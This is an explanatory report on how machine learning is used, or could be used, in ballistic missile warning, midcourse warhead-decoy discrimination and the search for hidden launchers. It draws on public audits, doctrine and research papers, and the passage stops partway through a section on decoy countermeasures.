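# Machine learning in missile defence and the search for hidden nuclear missiles

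## What do missile warning, missile defence and the search for hidden missiles involve?

A ballistic missile is a rocket that burns its engines for a few minutes and then coasts to its target like a thrown ball. Those with the longest range, intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), can fly more than 5,500 km and carry nuclear warheads. Armed forces work to detect ballistic missiles in flight, shoot them down, and locate them before launch. For all three tasks they are now turning to machine learning, which is software that learns from examples to classify, detect or predict instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Much of the work is secret, so public knowledge of it rests largely on government audits, military doctrine and the calculations of independent physicists.

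Missile warning, missile defence and the search for hidden missiles are three different jobs. Missile warning means telling leaders that someone has launched missiles, from where, and roughly where they are heading, but it does not stop the missiles. Missile defence means trying to destroy a missile or its warhead in flight. The search for hidden missiles takes place before any launch, to locate launchers and submarines so that a state can watch them or, in a war, destroy them.

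The jobs support one another. A single unit of Space Operations Command, the branch of the US Space Force responsible for missile warning, runs the command's infrared satellites and ground radars. The unit also cues missile defence forces, meaning that it tells their radars and interceptors where to look. Missile warning begins at launch. "Our job really starts at launch," said Gurpartap Sandhoo of the Space Development Agency, which is building a new set of US warning satellites, in Space4Peace's *Countering missile threats 'left of launch'*. Work before launch falls to intelligence, often with different technology and separate budgets.

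### One missile, from launch to impact

A North Korean ICBM fired at Boston would travel about 11,000 km in about 40 minutes, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study of whether US defences could stop such an attack. The flight has three phases.

In the boost phase, the missile climbs with its engines burning. This lasts three to five minutes for current ICBMs, depending on the design. The physicists estimate that North Korea's liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 burns for 289 seconds in total, and its newer solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 for only about 170. The Missile Defense Agency, which develops US defences, says a missile is easiest to detect in this phase because its exhaust is bright and hot. Infrared satellites pick up that heat against the background of the Earth. GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), an audit by the US Congress's watchdog,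 explains that the traditional warning satellites sit about 22,000 miles up, where they keep pace with the Earth's rotation and can watch one region continuously. A satellite in low orbit is far closer to the missile but can see any one place for only about ten minutes, so continuous coverage requires hundreds of them.

Radar sends out radio waves and times the echo, which gives the distance and motion of an object, but the object has to be above the radar's horizon. The United States therefore keeps some of its radars near North Korea, two of them in Japan and others on ships. Together, the satellites and these forward radars should report the launch within a minute. No boost-phase defence currently exists. To shoot the missile down at this stage, a rocket interceptor on land, at sea or in the air would typically have to launch within about 500 km of the meeting point and less than a minute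 after detection.

The midcourse phase begins when the engines stop and the bright plume that revealed the missile disappears. It lasts 20 to 30 minutes. The warhead, perhaps a metre long, separates from the rocket and coasts through space at more than 7 km per second. It travels with the spent final stage, bits of insulation and other debris, and any decoys the attacker has packed. Because there is no air, a foil balloon follows the same path as a warhead. Large radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom can track this group of objects, and because the path is ballistic, computers can predict where it leads. Radars that use shorter wavelengths give finer detail, and operators use them to attempt *discrimination*, which means telling the warhead from the decoys and debris.

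Infrared sensors still help in midcourse, but they must be tuned to long wavelengths to detect a cool object against the colder background of space. The US Army was studying this approach by the 1960s, according to the National Research Council's *Making Sense of Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012). Such sensors are carried by the interceptors of the Ground-based Midcourse Defense, the only system the United States has deployed to protect its mainland against ICBMs. Each of its 44 interceptors releases a "kill vehicle" that steers into the chosen object and destroys it by collision. The American Physical Society calculates that the objects appear to the kill vehicle as points about one minute before impact, and that it can resolve their shapes only in the last few seconds. The system destroyed its target in 11 of 20 tests since 1999, under conditions that the Pentagon rated as low in realism.

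The terminal phase begins when the warhead re-enters the atmosphere, at an altitude of about 100 km, and lasts less than a minute. Lamb (2026), who chaired the physicists' group, puts it at about 30 seconds in *The Golden Dome Proposal*. Air resistance strips away light decoys, but only in the final ten seconds or so. Radars and infrared sensors near the target can follow the warhead as it slows and heats up, though nuclear explosions in the atmosphere could blind them. Interceptors must be close to what they protect, so a terminal defence can cover a city or a base but not a country. Lamb's slides list the US Army's THAAD as the current system for this phase, but the Army built it against shorter-range missiles, and its use against much faster ICBM warheads is still a proposal.

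### Why states hide their missiles

A state that fears a nuclear attack wants to be sure that enough of its own nuclear weapons would survive for it to retaliate. Strategists call this ability *second-strike capability*. Deterrence depends heavily on it, because a government that expects nuclear retaliation has little reason to attack. A *counterforce* strike, which targets an adversary's nuclear forces rather than its cities, threatens this capability. If such a strike could destroy all of those forces at once, the attacker would not have to fear retaliation.

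There are several ways to protect missiles against such a strike. One is to keep them in silos, underground launch tubes with heavy lids, which an attacker can destroy only by landing a powerful warhead very close by. Satellites can photograph silos during construction, so the attacker knows exactly where to aim. Building more silos also helps, because the attacker needs more warheads to destroy them. China appears to have been building hundreds since about 2021, which would force an attacker to use hundreds of warheads.

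A mobile launcher, a vehicle that carries, raises and fires a ballistic missile, relies on concealment instead. It can wait in a tunnel or forest and move at night. Crews have to fuel a liquid-propellant missile before launch and cannot leave it fuelled for long, whereas a solid-propellant missile is easier to move and hide and quicker to fire. North Korea displayed twelve launchers for its largest ICBM at a parade in February 2023 and has fired shorter-range missiles from railcars. The physicists' study rates rail-mobile ICBMs as harder to destroy than those at fixed bases but easier than those on roads, presumably because a train can only be where there is track.

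Submarines are the best-hidden missile launchers. Sea water absorbs radar waves and light, so sensors that work well from orbit do poorly against a submerged submarine, and searchers depend mostly on sound. Many strategists therefore regard missile submarines as the most secure part of a nuclear force.

Missile defence can serve the same end. In 1975 the United States activated a system to help part of its ICBM force survive a Soviet attack, but shut it down in 1976 because of its cost and doubts about whether it worked, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2019). But an adversary may see a defence of the whole country as part of a plan to strike first, because even if it failed against a full attack, it might still stop the few missiles the adversary had left after a counterforce strike.

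Missile defence raises worries about *strategic stability*, a condition in which no nuclear state has a strong incentive to strike first or to build up its forces quickly. The conference abstract *The "Golden Dome"* (2026), named for the nationwide missile shield the US government is planning, calls defence against large arsenals "strategically destabilizing". The American Physical Society likewise reports that US defences give Russia and China an incentive to add missiles as a hedge, although it notes that some analysts disagree.

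*Launch on warning* means firing nuclear missiles after an attack is detected but before it lands. A state with vulnerable silos can use this policy instead of hiding its missiles, because they will have left before the silos are hit. The decision to launch then rests entirely on sensors. Officers must confirm the detection, leaders must confer, and crews must carry out the order, all within the attacking missiles' flight time of 30 or 40 minutes, or far less if a submarine fires from near the coast. Warning systems have produced false alarms before, and nobody can recall a missile launched because of one.

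### From detection to strike

Military planners break the work of hitting a target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) traces the phrase to a prediction by General Ronald Fogleman, then head of the US Air Force, that early in the 21st century it would become possible to target anything that moves on the Earth's surface. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, uses the sequence's common nickname, the "kill chain".

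Finding means noticing something that might be a target, and fixing means establishing what and where it is. Tracking means following it as it moves. Targeting, in the narrow sense, means choosing a weapon, checking that the strike is lawful and within the commander's rules, and getting approval. Engaging means attacking the target, and assessment means checking whether the attack worked. Staff often run several steps at once.

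The doctrine also shows why a mobile launcher is so much harder to attack than a silo. Planning for a day of air operations generally begins 72 hours ahead. That is early enough for a fixed target, but a mobile launcher may have left long before the attack, so the whole chain may have to run in minutes. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) shows that it can, with an example from April 2003. Someone reported Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood at about 2 p.m., and a bomber changed course at 2:48 and had bombed the site by 3 p.m. But speed does not correct a mistake in the first two steps of the chain, and Saddam survived. American soldiers captured him that December.

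Missile defence follows the same six steps, except that the launch reveals the target. The table compares the two. Its last column shows where machine learning could help, but is not evidence that any armed force uses it there.

| Step | Missile in flight | Launcher on the ground | Where machine learning can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | A satellite registers a hot plume | Analysts search images for a suspicious vehicle | Telling plumes from fires or glare; flagging launcher-like shapes |
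| Fix | Sensors estimate the launch point and missile type | Analysts confirm identity and position | Classifying the missile or vehicle |
| Track | Radars follow the warhead and the objects around it | Aircraft or satellites keep the vehicle in view | Linking detections into one track; predicting movement |
| Target | Operators and computers choose an object and assign interceptors | Staff choose a weapon and seek approval | Discrimination; ranking targets and matching weapons to them |
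| Engage | The kill vehicle homes in | A bomb or missile strikes | Recognising the target in the weapon's own sensor |
| Assess | Radars and infrared sensors look for signs of a hit | Analysts compare images from before and after | Detecting change |

A *track* is a series of sensor detections that a computer or operator judges to come from one moving object. *Sensor fusion* combines data from several sensors into one estimate of what is present and where, and it can help at every step. Most opportunities to use machine learning are in recognition, where software has to identify something in the data.

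### How a classifier decides

A classifier is software that sorts things into categories. To train one, engineers collect many examples and label each with the right answer, such as whether an image shows a launcher or only a fuel truck. The program starts with more or less arbitrary internal numbers, predicts a label for each example, and measures its error. A procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. Finally, the engineers test the classifier on examples they kept out of the training, because a program can do very well on images it was trained on and badly on new ones.

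A classifier usually outputs a score rather than a yes or no, and someone has to set the threshold above which the score counts as a detection. Lowering the threshold catches more real targets but also produces more *false positives*, which are detections of something that is not there. Better training or better sensors can reduce both missed targets and false positives, but changing the threshold of a given classifier only reduces one at the expense of the other.

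An email spam filter shows how to measure this. Suppose 1,000 messages arrive, 100 of them spam. The filter flags 90, of which 80 are spam and 10 are genuine.

- *Precision* is the share of detections that are real: 80 out of 90, or 89%.
- *Recall* is the share of real cases that the system detects: 80 out of 100, or 80%.
- The *base rate* is how common the thing sought is among everything examined: 100 out of 1,000, or 10%.

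If a lower threshold makes the filter flag 95 of the spam messages but also 60 genuine ones, recall rises to 95% and precision drops to 61%.

The base rate does its damage more quietly. Go back to the first threshold and suppose that only 10 of the 1,000 messages are spam. The filter is exactly as good as before. It catches 8 of the 10, and it wrongly flags about 11 of the 990 genuine messages, the same proportion as earlier. Precision has fallen from 89% to about 42%, so that most of what it flags is now innocent. In general, if *r* is the recall, *b* the base rate and *f* the share of innocent cases that the system wrongly flags,

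precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When *b* is very small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless *f* is even smaller. A country may have a few dozen launchers among millions of vehicles, so a high score on a test set of half launchers and half trucks is weak evidence of how well a search of the whole country would work.

The right threshold depends on the classifier's task. A state planning a counterforce strike needs recall close to 100%, because a single missed launcher can destroy a city. It may accept many false positives if it has the weapons and time to deal with them. A midcourse defence also needs to avoid misses, but its false positives use up interceptors. US operators would fire four or five at each object they could not rule out, and at four each the present 44 would cover eleven objects. Nuclear warning has the lowest base rate of the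 three. Missile launches are common in tests and regional wars, but no country has ever been attacked with nuclear missiles, so every alarm of such an attack has so far been false.

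## How does machine learning sort real missile launches from false ones?

An infrared warning satellite detects anything hot and bright enough, so warning crews handle many false detections long before any alarm could reach a national leader. Machine learning can help remove some of them, but it is used late in the processing, which starts with a few bright dots in an image.

The main US missile-warning system is the Space Based Infrared System (SBIRS). The Defense Department developed it to replace the Defense Support Program, which began in 1970. The Space Force retired that program's last two satellites in September 2026 (Albon, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, 2026). Each SBIRS satellite above the equator carries two sensors. A scanner sweeps the Earth continuously, and a more accurate "starer" watches a region the crew selects.

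### From a hot spot to a missile report

A grid of tiny detectors turns infrared light into electrical signals, which form an image. Most of the image is background, such as warm ground and sunlit cloud. Software has to remove this background, a step engineers call clutter suppression. One simple method subtracts the previous image from the new one, which removes anything that hasn't changed. The software then compares each remaining bright spot with a threshold.

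*A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) uses a modelled satellite to show how engineers can choose this threshold. They first set the chance of mistaking sensor noise for a target, here one in a million, and then calculate the chance of detecting a real one. From 22,000 miles up, the signal from the modelled ICBM plume is about 780,000 times stronger than the noise, so the satellite is practically certain to detect it. The signal from the airframe of an SR-71, a very fast spy plane, is only 7.8 times stronger, but the satellite still detects it 99.9% of the time. It almost never detects a civilian jet engine.

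Sensor noise is therefore a minor problem for large missiles. But even at a rate of one in a million, a grid of a million detectors would produce one such noise spot per image, on average.

The next step removes most of the false detections by using software to link spots in successive images into tracks. Random noise seldom lines up from one image to the next, whereas a missile moves steadily and speeds up. In the low-orbit satellites that GAO audited, a track from a single satellite is two-dimensional. It contains the object's position in the image, its motion across the image and its brightness. One satellite cannot measure distance this way, so computers on the ground have to combine tracks from satellites at different angles to get a three-dimensional path.

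Software or a crew can then compare the track with what is known about missile types, including how brightly and how long each burns and how steeply it climbs. Crews can tell the class of missile and where it is heading from SBIRS data, according to C4ISRNET's *How the Space Force foiled an Iranian missile attack* (2021).

A crew makes the final check and sends the report. On the night of 7 January 2020, Iran fired more than a dozen ballistic missiles at US and allied forces in Iraq. The 2nd Space Warning Squadron in Colorado had expected retaliation for the killing of an Iranian general and had planned how to aim its staring sensors. No siren went off. The crew recognised the type of missile, worked out the likely impact areas and telephoned two command centres, and a largely automated network carried the warning to the bases. The missiles were in the air for about six minutes. The Space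 Force keeps the crew's exact reporting time secret, but the squadron's commander said it was less than half the time the rules allowed. Troops reached their bunkers and nobody died, although doctors later treated 110 people for brain injuries. Commanders had also partly evacuated the bases that day after an intelligence report, so the warning alone does not explain why nobody died.

### What produces false tracks

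Some false tracks have natural causes. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*, reviews a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for US nuclear forces. It lists the aurora, solar glare and interference as background noise. The retired satellites also detected forest fires and volcanic eruptions, which was useful to other agencies but a nuisance to missile-warning crews.

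Human activity causes other false alarms. A satellite passing through the field of view can resemble a missile, and the explosion of an airliner shot down in flight would also be visible to SBIRS, as CSIS, a Washington think tank, notes. A rocket carrying a satellite produces much the same flare as a ballistic missile. It is a real launch, but the crew still has to establish that it is not an attack.

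Most of these differ from a missile in how they behave over time. A fire stays in place, and an explosion flashes and fades without climbing. Glare depends on the angle between the Sun, a reflecting surface and the satellite, so a second satellite elsewhere may not detect it. Experienced operators look for these differences, and a classifier can learn them too.

The 2011 instruction acknowledges that crews can adjust the rate of false reports but never reduce it to zero. John Stengel, a director at Northrop Grumman, which built the SBIRS sensors, told C4ISRNET that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks.

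### Northrop Grumman's false-track software

The best-documented use of machine learning in missile warning is a filter called False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, which Northrop Grumman developed for SBIRS. Anita McCorvey, who led the team that maintained the warning satellites, proposed it in a contest at Space Systems Command, which buys the Space Force's satellites. Her proposal beat more than 80 others. Kane, in *Three innovative ideas win fast-track funding in SSC’s inaugural Fight Tonight Competition*, likened the planned system to a spam filter. The contest provided $3 million of the project's $5.4 million budget, according to Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*.

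Space Force crews were tracking more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. Machine learning software measures dozens of features of each track, including motion, speed and altitude, and classifies the track as real or false in real time. Its developers used logs of past operations to build it. In a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the software removed 80% of the false ones without discarding any real event.

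Even after a filter removes 80% of false tracks, most of the remaining tracks are false. Before filtering, one track in 1,201 is real, or 0.08%. After filtering, 240 false tracks remain for each real one, so precision rises fivefold to one in 241, or 0.4%. For half of the remaining tracks to be real, the filter would have to remove 1,199 of every 1,200 false ones.

The crew benefits from a lighter workload. At 6,500 events a month, the crew must check a new track about every seven minutes, day and night. Removing 80% of the false ones lengthens the interval to about 33 minutes.

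The 1,200 are raw tracks on operators' screens, not alerts to a president, and the crew dismisses nearly all of them.

The published counts are hard to reconcile. If one event in 1,201 is real and there are 6,500 events a month, there are about 65 real events a year, but the squadron's commander told C4ISRNET that his crews had seen around 1,000 missiles in 2020. The Space Force may count a salvo as one event, or the figures may come from different stages of processing. CSIS gives another figure, 8,000 infrared events in all of 2014. The ratio of 1,200 to one is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

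The filter reportedly discarded no real launches, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many of the 100,000 tracks were real, and neither Sodders nor Kane gives the number. If the mix matched ordinary operations, about 83 were real. A filter that misses 3.5% of launches would still have a 5% chance of catching all 83 (0.965^83 ≈ 0.05). The developers may well have included more than 83. With 1,000 real launches, a filter would have the same 5% chance of a perfect score if it missed 0.3% of launches.

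Astronomers on the ATLAS asteroid survey faced a similar problem and published their misses. They had far more false tracks than real ones and trained a classifier to reduce them. *A Two-Stage Deep Learning Detection Classifier for the ATLAS Asteroid Survey* (2021) reports that the classifier removed about 90% of the false tracks and lost 0.4% of the real objects. A missile's hot plume may be much easier to classify than an asteroid. Still, a filter that removes most false tracks and never loses a real one would be unusual, and a large test would be needed to show that it works that well.

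**Did the software enter service?** The Space Force planned to accept the software by March 2025. *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, an Aviation Week article by Reim, also reported that it would start work in the SBIRS ground stations that year. No public announcement appears to confirm that this happened, and no independent body appears to have published a test of the claimed 80% reduction in false missile tracks. The public information about the software's performance comes from Northrop Grumman and its customer, the Space Force.

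The Space Force replaced much of the surrounding ground system. In September 2025 Space Operations Command accepted new software from a programme called FORGE, which processes data from SBIRS and is meant to serve its successors. Neither its announcement nor Space Systems Command's mentions machine learning or the false-track filter. A different company, SciTec, wrote FORGE's processing software. *Firefly's SciTec Achieves Operational Milestone for U.S. Space Force FORGE System*, a press release from SciTec's parent company, quotes SciTec's president as saying that the software uses machine learning to process data from satellites in all orbits, but gives no performance figures. If the supplier is right, US warning crews probably use some machine learning today. We don't know whether they use Northrop Grumman's filter. The Space Force may have built it into FORGE, dropped it, or fielded it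 without announcing it.

### Why people and other checks remain

A missed launch does far more harm than a false track, which only takes up some of an operator's time. Missing a launch could have left the troops in Iraq outside their bunkers, and missing a nuclear missile would be much worse.

This difference determines how cautious a filter should be. Let *c* be the loss from having an operator check a track, *L* the loss from missing a launch, and *p* the probability that the track is real. Discarding the track unseen makes sense only if *pL* is less than *c*. If a missed launch is as bad as a million wasted checks, the filter should discard only tracks with less than a one-in-a-million chance of being real. A test on 100,000 tracks cannot show that a classifier is reliable at that level.

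The software could get round the problem by labelling tracks instead of deleting them. The two descriptions of the filter differ on whether it does this. The Space Force wrote of reducing the number of false events shown to operators. Stengel told C4ISRNET that the software would still show the operator a doubtful track, marked as unlikely to be a missile, and that he had never heard of anyone replacing the human. Labelling is safer, but it saves less work, and an operator who has seen the label be right thousands of times may stop looking closely.

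Other sensors provide checks that do not depend on the classifier. A second infrared satellite can show whether the object is climbing. Suppose, for illustration, that it ruled out 99% of the remaining 240 false tracks. Two or three would then be left for each launch. But this requires the two satellites to make different mistakes, and a large fire could produce a false track on both because it is hot from every angle. Strategic Command's 2011 instruction therefore also relies on a second kind of sensor, normally a ground radar, to judge whether a possible missile is a threat. Glare and fires do not affect radar, but it cannot detect a missile until the missile rises above the radar's horizon.

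The amount of checking also depends on who will receive the warning. Hayes explains that the instruction sets separate standards for two kinds of warning. For short-range missiles aimed at troops in the field, commanders want the fastest possible report and accept more false ones, since an error means an unnecessary run to a bunker. Warning of a nuclear attack on North America has to be unambiguous, and it goes through the joint US-Canadian command NORAD, whose commander assesses it for both governments.

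### Too few real launches to learn from

Because real launches are rare, overall accuracy is a misleading measure in training. Based on the Space Force's figures, a program that labelled every track false would be right 99.92% of the time but would miss every missile. Engineers can correct for this by giving real launches more weight or repeating them in the training data, but neither method adds new information about missiles.

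The real examples also don't include a large nuclear attack, because nobody has recorded one. Most of the missiles that SBIRS registers come from tests and regional wars, including those in Yemen, Syria and Armenia in 2020. Engineers can simulate a large attack, but a classifier trained on the simulation will learn their assumptions about plumes, clouds and sensors.

*Intelligent Decision Support for Target Tracking Analysis and Characterization* (Ray, Conlon and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier and a false-data filter for infrared satellite data, both trained on synthetic examples. Six Space Force operators used the tools in a simulated live scenario and rated them as more usable than their current system. The operators and software together classified the data more accurately than the software alone, which supports keeping a person involved. But the sample was small, and because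 the scenario was simulated, the experiment could not show what happens when real data differ from the simulation.

New missile types are the hardest case. The asteroid classifier did poorly on kinds of images missing from its training data, so its developers had to build new training sets for them. Northrop Grumman says that when a country modifies a missile or builds a new one, engineers likewise add it to its filter's training data. That works once someone has observed the missile or correctly guessed its behaviour. If a missile burns or climbs in an unfamiliar way on its first flight, the software may be less likely than an experienced operator to recognise it.

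### Dimmer and faster targets

Solid-fuel missiles are harder to detect because they tend to burn out sooner. A hypothetical sensor that scanned each place every ten seconds would get 17 observations of North Korea's solid-fuel Hwasong-18 while its engines burned, against 28 of the older, liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15. With fewer observations, the software has less data to build a track from and the crew has less time to judge it.

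The other change is that targets are dimmer. Hypersonic weapons fly at more than five times the speed of sound, mostly inside the atmosphere, and they can manoeuvre. After their booster burns out, a satellite has to follow the much weaker glow of a body heated by the air. Under the assumptions of the SR-71 calculation, the satellite would detect an object half as bright only about 20% of the time in a single look. Lowering the threshold enough to restore a 99.9% detection rate would let noise pass as a target about one time in five, instead of one in a million. Combining several looks eases this trade-off if there is time for them.

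Moving the satellite closer helps more. In the same model, a satellite in low orbit is about thirty times nearer, so it receives a signal 900 times stronger. This stronger signal is a large part of the case for the new constellation that the Space Development Agency is building in low orbit, with at least 300 to 500 satellites and a planned cost of nearly $35 billion up to 2029. But a satellite in low orbit moves quickly over the ground, so the background in its images changes constantly and simple subtraction no longer removes it.

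Defense Department officials told GAO that detecting targets in heavy clutter is "the most uncertain aspect" of these satellites. The algorithms for this need not use machine learning, but any classifier can sort only the detections they pass on. The Space Development Agency responds that its contractors have shown in orbit that they can suppress clutter for a range of targets. Those demonstrations used the first, experimental batch of satellites. Operators had to tell these satellites in advance when to record, and the raw data then took days to send down. The agency says one of the satellites tracked a short-range ballistic missile throughout its flight. An operational satellite has to detect an unannounced launch and report it almost at once, and the agency planned to try this for the first time with the next batch.

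GAO also found that the agency had overrated the maturity of its technology. The Pentagon uses a nine-step scale, on which satellite technology counts as mature at step six, once a prototype has worked in a realistic environment. The agency claimed that its tracking satellites had reached step six or seven before the first two operational batches began, but by then three of the contractors had never demonstrated a tracking satellite in low orbit. The agency had also rated each satellite as a single item, which hid differences in maturity between the sensor, the flight software and the laser links. To keep to the schedule, one contractor launched experimental satellites without the software that processes images on board. The first satellite received that software in March 2025, after almost two years in orbit.

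In an internal document dated 16 January, which Bloomberg obtained, the Space Force ranked the network among its lowest-performing programmes of 2025 and warned of a high probability that serious defects would be discovered only in orbit, according to The Straits Times' *US Space Force missile alert satellites at risk of critical defects*. The Space Force also called the programme revolutionary for missile surveillance and said the contractors were improving.

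Alternatives exist, but none is quick. GAO listed 2026 as the year planned for the first launch of the direct successors to SBIRS. The Space Force is also buying satellites for medium orbit, 12 in a first group and 10 so far in a second, according to Space Systems Command's *USSF's Resilient Missile Warning Program Achieves Critical Design Milestone*. It expects that system to be running in the early 2030s, according to SIGNAL Media's *Warning Systems Enabled by Medium-Earth Orbit Are Crucial*. Its 2027 budget request included no money for the SBIRS successors that would watch the North Pole, saying the satellites in low and medium orbit would cover it. A House committee voted to keep the polar satellites going with $415 million, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Space Force FY27 Budget Request for Key Orbital Capabilities*. GAO's findings suggest the committee had good reason, since the shortest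 path for a missile from Russia or China to the United States runs over the Arctic.

### China and Russia

Evidence about machine learning in Chinese and Russian early warning is much weaker. Both countries operate warning radars and infrared satellites and have the same reasons as the United States to want fewer false tracks. Press reports in 2025, still unconfirmed, described a Chinese data platform for early warning. Even if accurate, they would be weak evidence, because such a platform could combine data from many sensors by fixed rules rather than machine learning, and engineers could build it without any warning crew relying on it.

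Northrop Grumman's filter at least has a budget, a described method and a claimed test result, although the claim comes from interested parties. There is no comparable evidence for judging the Chinese platform. Russia's use of machine learning in missile warning is best treated as unknown, because the existence of modern radars and satellites is not evidence about the software that sorts their data.

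## Can machine learning tell warheads from decoys and follow manoeuvring missiles?

After a missile's engines burn out, the defence has to pick out the warhead from everything travelling with it. Learned classifiers can do this well in simulations. But the attacker chooses what the decoys look like, and there appears to be no public test of a learned classifier against decoys that were missing from its training data. With a glide vehicle, which steers through the upper atmosphere, the defence may have only one object to follow, but it cannot calculate where that object will turn.

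### What separates a warhead from a balloon

In space, gravity accelerates a light balloon and a heavy warhead equally, so the defence cannot tell them apart by their paths and has to look for other differences.

The *radar cross-section* measures how large an object appears to a radar. It depends on the object's shape and material and on the angle from which the radar sees it, so the echo of a turning object strengthens and fades. A missile can spin its warhead to keep it stable. The spinning warhead also wobbles, its axis slowly tracing a cone, whereas loose debris tumbles. The two motions make the echo vary in different patterns.

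Radar can also pick up the wobble through the Doppler effect. A surface moving towards the radar at speed *v* raises the frequency of the echo by 2*vf*/*c*, where *f* is the radar's frequency and *c* is the speed of light. For a 10 GHz radar, an object approaching at 7 km per second shifts the echo by about 467,000 Hz. A wobble that moves part of the surface at 1 metre per second adds or subtracts only about 67 Hz. Engineers call this the *micro-Doppler* shift. At 3 GHz it would be 20 Hz, which is harder to measure.

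Infrared sensors can measure temperature and how fast it changes. A heavy object stores more heat, so it cools more slowly. As a rough illustration, ignoring heat from the Sun and the Earth, a room-temperature plastic balloon with a wall a tenth of a millimetre thick would at first cool by more than 1°C a second, while a warhead with an outer shell one centimetre thick would cool by about 1°C a minute.

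An object's weight starts to affect its path only when it re-enters the atmosphere. Air pushes equally hard on two objects of the same size, shape and speed, so one with a thousandth of the mass decelerates a thousand times as fast. This difference is the hardest to fake, but it appears too late for a midcourse defence.

Research on these signals is extensive. *Research progress on radar target recognition of ballistic missile* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites more than 150 works, many on measuring the wobble.

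### What learned classifiers have achieved

*Recurrent neural networks for discrimination of exo-atmospheric targets*, a 2019 paper on infrared data, argues that machine learning is useful because engineers struggle to describe these rhythms in hand-written rules. A neural network, a program that passes data through layers of adjustable numbers, can find the patterns itself.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a network that uses only radar cross-section, described in *A Hierarchical Attention Model for Local and Global Feature Integration*. They simulated seven targets with different shapes and wobbles, each flying nine trajectories. The simulated radar operated at 10 GHz and measured the targets 100 times a second. The network received two seconds of data at a time, or 200 numbers.

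The network first slides short filters along the row. Each filter is a pattern of 3, 6 or 12 numbers and gives a high output wherever the data resemble that pattern. Later stages apply more filters to those outputs and so respond to longer patterns, such as a repeating wobble. Between stages, a step called attention strengthens the outputs that help to tell the targets apart and weakens the rest. The last stage scores each of the seven targets, and the network chooses the one with the highest score.

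The network chose correctly 97.0% of the time, and did worse when the simulated radar data were noisier. Wu and colleagues tested it on three trajectories they had left out of the training data, so the result shows that it could handle new flight paths. But the same seven targets appeared in both training and testing, so the result doesn't show how the network would perform on a new target.

Results from infrared data are similar. In *A Multi-Dimensional Feature Fusion Recognition Method for Space Infrared Dim Targets*, Zhang, Rao and colleagues (2024) simulated 50 seconds of observations of five kinds of object: a warhead, a heavy decoy that spun and wobbled like the warhead, a balloon, a light decoy shaped like the warhead, and debris. Their method uses fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of membership in a class instead of a strict yes or no. It classified 88.0% of the objects correctly.

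That figure understates how well the method separated warheads from other objects, which is the distinction that matters. It recognised 97.5% of the warheads and mistook only 0.5% of the other objects for warheads. Most of its errors came from confusing one harmless object with another.

But these results come from the easiest of five simulated scenes. In the hardest, the method recognised 62.5% of warheads, down from 97.5%. A neural network that Zhang and colleagues ran for comparison had the best overall accuracy of any method in the easiest scene, but the share of warheads it recognised fell from 92% there to 28.5% in the hardest.

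Both teams simulated all their data. *Using a Kernel Adatron for Object Classification with RCS Data* (2010), which describes an earlier classifier developed with US Army support, also used only simulated data. *Neural Network For Exo-Atmospheric Target Discrimination* (1998) trained its network on simulated infrared data too, but its test included recordings from real flights. The network could tell warheads from boosters and debris, though the abstract mentions no decoys. This is some evidence that training on simulations can carry over to real objects, at least when nobody has tried to disguise them.

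An unfamiliar decoy is a problem for an ordinary classifier, which has to give every object one of the labels it has learned. *Radar HRRP Open Set Recognition Using Hierarchical Prototype Learning* (2024) proposes a method that can also label a radar target as unknown. An "unknown" label would warn the crew, but they would still have to decide whether to shoot at the object.

### Ten warheads among a hundred decoys

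Suppose an attacker sends 10 warheads and 100 decoys, and a classifier labels 90% of the warheads and 20% of the decoys as warheads. The defence engages 29 objects, 9 warheads and 20 decoys, and ignores one warhead. If it fires two interceptors at each object, it needs 58, more than the 44 that now defend the US mainland.

| Classifier | Warheads ignored | Objects to engage | Interceptors at two each | Interceptors at four each |
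|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 110 | 220 | 440 |
| Labels 90% of warheads and 20% of decoys as warheads | 1 | 29 | 58 | 116 |
| Labels 97.5% of warheads and 0.5% of decoys as warheads (Zhang and colleagues, easiest scene) | 0.25 on average | about 10 | about 21 | 41 |

The classifier in the second row reduces the number of interceptors needed by almost three-quarters, but 44 are still too few. At two per object, they would cover 22 of the 29 objects, including about seven of the ten warheads on average, so about three warheads would get through even if every engagement succeeded. At four per object, the lower of the two figures that the American Physical Society gives for current US practice, they would cover only 11 objects.

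Missed warheads are a harder problem to fix than interceptors wasted on decoys. If the classifier recognises each of ten warheads with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, it has only a 35% chance of recognising all ten. To have a 95% chance, it would need to recognise each one with a probability of about 99.5%.

The same classifier would be more useful in a small attack. Against one warhead and ten decoys, it would typically leave three objects to engage. At four interceptors per object, the defence would need 12 interceptors instead of 44, but it would still have a one in ten chance of ignoring the only warhead.

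The last row of the table is the optimistic case, which assumes that performance in a real attack would match that in the easiest simulated scene. The present 44 interceptors would then be just enough, even at four per object. The argument is therefore mainly about whether the classifier would perform as well against an attacker who is trying to defeat it as it does in simulation.

### The attacker chooses the decoys

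The best-known reason to doubt that machine learning can tell warheads from decoys comes from the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Countermeasures* (2000), a study by a group of physicists and engineers led by Andrew Sessler. Making a warhead look like a decoy, a tactic the study calls anti-simulation, is much easier than the difficult task of building a decoy that looks exactly like a warhead. The attacker puts the warhead inside a balloon of aluminium-coated plastic and releases it with many similar empty balloons. The study concludes that the attacker could make the balloons indistinguishable to radar and to infrared sensors, including those on the kill vehicle.

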